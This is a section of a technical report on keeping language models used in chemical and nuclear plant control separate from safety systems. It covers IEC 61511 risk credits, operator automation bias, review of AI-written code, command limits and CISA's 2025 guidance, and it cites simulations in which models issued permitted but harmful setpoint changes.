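A plant can be safe with an unreliable language model in its ordinary controls, as long as something else prevents accidents. Most of the products and pilots described so far take this approach. Their makers keep the model out of safety functions, so most of IEC 61508's requirements don't apply, and rely on a separate safety system, human approval and technical limits. This design is usually legitimate, but a model can make the safety system act more often than its engineers planned for, people often approve wrong advice, and a series of commands that are each permitted can still end in an emergency shutdown.

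### Why separation makes sense

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) considers how nuclear plants could use AI that nobody can fully trust. One answer is to make no safety claim for the AI and to base the claim that the plant is safe on conventional systems running alongside it. In the reactor example, the pressure switch closes the feed valve at 12 bar whatever setpoint a model has chosen. An assessor can examine the switch, a few lines of logic and the valve without proving that the model is right, which would be hard. Bye notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94% correct answers, while nuclear control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

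Process plants already treat their ordinary control systems as separate from the safety system. The safety consultancy Kenexis explains in its podcast on IEC 61511 that a distributed control system (DCS) doesn't have to meet that standard, because it isn't the shutdown system. The safety system exists partly because control loops fail and operators mistype setpoints. On this view, a language model is one more fallible part of a control system that was never assumed to be perfect.

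The argument works only if the model can't affect the safety function, which is also the condition for level D in TR 5469. Bye calls this confinement, meaning that the AI has a limited set of inputs and outputs and no hidden links to anything else. Bye leaves open how to decide whether a system is confined, and some links are easy to miss. In the acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the agents couldn't change the trip limits. But the high-pressure protection opened the same hydrogen vent valve that ordinary control used, so a fault in that valve weakened both control and protection. A separate blowdown valve gave the gas another way out.

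### Ten times the demands, ten times the accidents

A safety function that works perfectly well can still let the accident rate rise. For a function that rarely has to act, the rate is roughly

$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{demand}} \times \text{PFD}$$

where PFD is again the probability of failure on demand. Suppose the reactor's PFD is 0.005. If the pressure reaches 12 bar once in ten years, the reactor bursts about once in 2,000 years. Now suppose a model raises output by running the reactor closer to its limit, and the pressure reaches 12 bar once a year. The reactor then bursts about once in 200 years.

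The safety system is unchanged and would still pass the same tests. But the risk is now five times the company's limit of one burst in 1,000 years. Meeting that limit would take a PFD of 0.001, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. More than one demand a year would also move the function into the high-demand category.

This can happen without the model making an obvious mistake. Owners buy optimisers to save energy or raise output, and both can mean running with less margin.

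In one scenario in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, a model caused the plant to trip earlier. A drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking. Without agents, the drum's low-level protection stopped the plant about 46 minutes into the run. When GPT-5 nano was in charge, with its commands checked only for whether they were permitted, it lowered the drum's level setpoint. This drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes.

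But agents can also reduce the number of demands on the safety system. In the same study, most versions of the agents cut plant stops by more than half, so an owner can't assume that a model will increase demands. The study doesn't show whether agents reduce demands overall, because every scenario began with a fault. A real plant runs without faults most of the time, and nobody has measured how many demands an agent would cause by intervening when nothing was wrong.

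An owner can watch for this by tracking how often each safety function acts. If a function normally acts once in ten years, the chance that it acts two or more times in any one year is only about 0.5%. Acting twice in the first year with a model would be a strong reason to switch the model off and investigate. A year in which the function never acts would be little evidence that the model is safe, since most years were like that before.

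### How much can ordinary control count for?

IEC 61511 limits how much a plant may rely on its ordinary control system to prevent accidents. Kenexis uses the example of a fired heater, which burns gas to heat a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The ordinary control system can turn the burner down to a minimum flame, and a hot-tube alarm can prompt an operator to act. A separate safety system cuts off the gas if both fail.

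An analyst may assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk from each protection in the ordinary control system. The minimum flame and the alarm can both count if a broken pump stopped the flow, for a combined factor of 100, but only one can count if the control system caused the problem. The table adds a safety system with a PFD of 0.01. It is also based on the assumption that a model choosing setpoints is part of the ordinary control system, which seems the natural reading.

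| Cause of the lost flow | How often | Credit for ordinary control | Burst tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump breaks | Once in 10 years | 100 | Once in 100,000 years |
| Control loop fails | Once in 10 years | 10 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Model chooses a bad setpoint | Once a year | 10 | Once in 1,000 years |

The frequency in the last row is invented, and a real one would be hard to find. IEC 61511 doesn't let an analyst assume that ordinary control fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Companies usually round this to once in ten years. Kenexis considers the figure pessimistic for a typical control loop, but language models have no comparable record. The rule sets only a minimum frequency, so if a model gives a dangerous setpoint once a month, the analysis has to use that rate. An owner who claims that dangerous failures are rarer than the minimum has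 to design the controller as a safety system, which brings back all the difficulties of IEC 61508.

The protections also have to be independent of each other. Under Kenexis's rule of thumb, two protections in one control system may share its processor but need separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. A note in the standard lists other shared parts to consider, including operator screens and engineering tools.

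A language model could easily become a shared part. If it both chooses the heater's flow setpoint and explains the alarms, the same misreading could lead it to reduce the flow and then tell the operator that the hot-tube alarm is a sensor fault. The analyst shouldn't give the alarm full credit unless the operator can see the original alarm and readings without the model. Similarly, if engineers use one model to write both the control and shutdown programs, both may contain the same misreading.

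### Do plants redo the hazard study?

A hazard study lists what can go wrong in a plant, how often each cause occurs and what prevents an accident. Adding a model can change all three. The team could update the existing study by working out, for each accident on the list, whether and how often the model could cause it and whether any of the protections depends on the model.

There seems to be no published survey of how often plants do this. Kenexis, a consultancy, says that changes to an ordinary control loop generally don't have to go through management of change, the formal procedure for assessing modifications. This is one firm's account, but its president has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994. If Kenexis is right, a team could treat adding a model that chooses setpoints like retuning a loop, and the safety engineers might never hear of it.

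### Will an operator catch bad advice?

Vendors of advisory products rely on operators to reject bad recommendations, but the most relevant control-room experiment tested only good ones. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people running a simulated formaldehyde plant with and without AI advice. The AI combined a probability model with reinforcement learning and suggested procedures and exact control values. The paper reports 47 participants, but its two groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. The participants were part of a larger experiment with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025).

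The people with AI support reacted faster, had fewer alarms and followed the operating procedure more accurately. But they recovered the plant about as well as the others, and their overall performance score was lower. They also had lower situational awareness, meaning they knew less about what the plant was doing. During critical alarms, they looked more at the AI's suggestion than at the written procedure. These results are exploratory, and the paper's abstract says awareness increased, which doesn't match the comparison between the groups. Abbas and colleagues also treated the AI's advice as the best possible, so their experiment can't show whether operators would notice a mistake in it.

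*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

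If operators did as well as the very experienced radiologists, their approval would stop fewer than half of the wrong recommendations. That would reduce the risk by a factor of less than two, whereas an analyst may assume a factor of ten for an operator's response to an alarm. Operators might do better, because they can check a pressure on a second gauge, while rating a mammogram is partly a matter of judgement. They might also do worse at the end of a night shift.

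Explanations don't necessarily help. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people watched drones that explained their decisions. They understood 62.5% of the situation when the drones acted correctly, but only 23% when the drones made a mistake. Five experts also accepted a wrong decision. The study concludes that explanations made the bias worse. This is a concern with language models because they can give a fluent reason for almost anything, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent text has this effect.

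A better model doesn't fully solve the problem, because people check reliable systems less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. An operator who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row probably won't read the next one very carefully.

### People make mistakes without AI too

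Operators also make mistakes on their own, and good advice prevents some of them. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students diagnosed faults in a nuclear plant. A support system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the benefit and the harm in one experiment. Correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. If people make equally many errors in both kinds of case without alerts, the alerts do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 40% of them are wrong:

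$$\frac{58.8}{58.8 + 86.6} \approx 0.40$$

Most assistants should meet that standard easily, though the calculation gives harmless and fatal errors equal weight. This supports giving operators an assistant, but it does little to support counting the operator as protection against the assistant, because the plant needs that protection only when the advice is wrong. When the advice was wrong in the prescribing experiment, people did worse than if they had received none.

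The laboratory results may also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. That is encouraging for control rooms, but wrong suggestions badly affected the radiologists, who were also experts doing a familiar task.

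Better procedures could help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen should therefore make it as easy to reject a recommendation as to accept it. Requiring a written explanation to reject but only one click to accept encourages operators to accept.

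*InSight-R* (2025) reports a trial of structured checking on a nuclear simulator. Six graduate students used a two-step verification card while competing for a speed prize, and none left out a step. The trial apparently had no comparison group, so they might have done as well without the card.

Bye makes the more radical suggestion of mixing bad advice with good so that operators have to stay alert. Doing this in a running plant would be reckless, but it would work well on a training simulator. It would also let the plant measure how many wrong recommendations its own operators reject, a figure that vendors don't publish.

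### Engineers who review generated code

There is little direct evidence that review works better for an engineer checking a PLC program than for an operator facing an alarm, though it should, because the engineer has more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written code affects reviewers, including their automation bias and fatigue. No published experiment seems to have tested these effects on PLC engineers.

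The evidence from ordinary software is limited. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that developers accept AI suggestions easily but eventually keep only 52% of them. This suggests that developers often find problems after accepting the code. In a plant, the program might already be running by then.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a 163-line program that passed its automated checks and its developer's review before a structured review found two serious problems. In a separate test on five items, one review session found 57% of the known defects, and a panel of three reviewer personas, apparently played by a language model, found 84%. These samples are too small to predict results for control code, but they support having more than one review.

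A second language model isn't a reliable substitute for a person who knows the equipment. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much subject knowledge it took to find the bug. In one case, all five reviews missed a wrong calculation method, flagged something else and rated the program correct. The faulty tank pump would be a similar test, since the code looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how the level switch is wired.

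### What each technical limit stops

Technical limits don't get tired, and they work the same way at 2 a.m. as at noon. But each one stops only certain errors.

| Limit | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Any direct command from the model | Wrong advice that a person carries out |
| List of permitted commands | Actions outside the list, such as disabling a trip | A permitted command at the wrong moment |
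| Range for each setpoint | Extreme values and many unit errors | A harmful value within the range |
| Fallback to conventional control | Lost connections, missing answers and faults that the software detects | A wrong answer that looks normal |

Read-only access is the strongest of these, provided the model's account has no permission to write. If the account can write to the database, only an instruction stops the model from doing so. It is safer for the plant to send copies of its readings out to the model and accept no connections in return. An attacker who takes over the model then has no direct route back into the plant, but can still mislead the people who read its advice.

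Fallback to the ordinary controller usually gets too little thought. When the model stops responding, that controller takes over the plant in whatever state the model left it. If the model has let a tank run nearly empty, returning to the normal setpoint may come too late to keep it from running dry. The software should therefore hand back control while the plant still has some margin, instead of waiting for an alarm.

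Limits on individual commands also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a tank contains 20 cubic metres of liquid, and a model may set both the inflow and the outflow to anything from 8 to 12 cubic metres an hour. If it sets the inflow to 8 and the outflow to 12, both values are within range, but the tank loses 4 cubic metres an hour and is empty after five hours. The software has to check the tank level that would result from both commands together.

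Something similar happened in one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, in which the hydrogen vent had lost most of its capacity. With no check on the consequences, GPT-5 nano repeatedly reduced the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. All the changes were permitted, and the plant ran longer than it would have without an agent. But the changes upset the balance between the reactor and the distillation column, and a drum ran low. The plant stopped at about 237 minutes, after the original fault had gone.

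Adding information to the prompt didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In several extra trials, the models kept asking for more liquid to flow out of a drum that was already draining, even though the prompt included the drum's level.

Checking a plan's consequences works better. When GPT-5 nano could act again every five minutes, the plant stopped in nine of the 20 scenarios without this check and in five when software first simulated each plan for the next 30 minutes. That is good evidence for simulating plans, though the software had a perfect copy of the plant. A 30-minute forecast also can't show that a tank will run empty in five hours. For slow processes, a simple rule based on a tank's level and how fast it is falling may be more useful than a detailed simulation.

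### What CISA and its partners recommend

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most direct official advice on these questions. Nine agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. One reason they give is that a model can invent plausible but false information.

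The agencies also advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because of safety and delays. They warn that when AI influences control directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. They recommend sending data out of the plant network instead of giving the AI access to it, and returning to conventional or manual control if the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. They say that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the system to fail and that owners should include these in their functional-safety procedures, which amounts to updating the hazard study.

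Another useful recommendation is to compare an AI system's false warnings with the number of real events. Suppose a pump fails twice a year, and an assistant predicts both failures but also gives one false warning a week. Only 2 of its 54 warnings a year are right. Operators would soon learn to ignore it, even though its maker could truthfully say that it predicts every failure.

The agencies "encourage" owners to follow these voluntary principles and set no penalty for ignoring them. They also leave important terms open. "Limit" doesn't mean "forbid", and the agencies don't say whether an operator who approves a type of action in advance counts as a person in the loop when the software carries it out a week later.

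The Siemens and Honeywell products are mostly less autonomous than the companies' talk of "autonomous execution" and autonomous control rooms suggests, so they conflict with the advice less than they seem to. The closest thing to a conflict is Honeywell's software replacing a faulty sensor reading or carrying out actions that the plant approved earlier, and a language model may not be making those decisions. A buyer who wants to follow the advice should ask for a list of every action the software can take without a person approving it at the time.

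### Separation or bypass?

Keeping a model outside the safety system is legitimate if the safety argument still holds when the model gives the worst answer it can deliver. It becomes a way to bypass safety assessment if the model affects safety in practice and nobody has assessed that effect. Either can be true of the same product, depending on how a plant uses it.

| Use | Legitimate if | A bypass if | Evidence that would settle it |
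|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing setpoints | The hazard study covers wrong setpoints | Nobody assessed the change | The updated study; safety-system demands before and after |
| Advising operators | Operators check the advice and reject bad recommendations | They follow everything, and the risk analysis still counts on their judgement | Records of wrong advice and what operators did |
| Writing control code | Engineers check the code and keep the safety program locked | The agent can change a trip limit unnoticed | Access settings; a comparison of program versions |
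| Searching old incident reports | Engineers use it away from the control room | Operators start using it for live decisions without an assessment | Records of who used it and when |

The last row is based on a concern Bye raised. A tool for searching incident reports needs little regulation while engineers use it at their desks. If operators use it for advice during an upset, it becomes part of the control loop and should meet the requirements for control-room advice. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should, for example when someone opens the tool on a control-room computer during a difficult shift.

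An "advisory" label is easy to misuse, but a high acceptance rate doesn't prove misuse. If operators accept all 1,000 of a model's recommendations, the advice may simply have been good. A better test is how many of the wrong recommendations operators reject. If 20 of the 1,000 were wrong and operators accepted all 20, their approval protected nothing, and the plant should treat the model as if it were in closed-loop use. Approval times also help show whether operators are checking the advice, because nobody can compare a recommendation with two gauges and a procedure in three seconds.

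There isn't enough public evidence to call any of the deployments described so far a bypass. Honeywell and Borouge, for example, haven't published a hazard study for their control-room trial, but companies rarely publish such studies, so they may have done one. Without it, outsiders can't confirm that the model is separate from the safety system. A customer, insurer or safety inspector can ask to see the study, which should be easy to provide if it exists.
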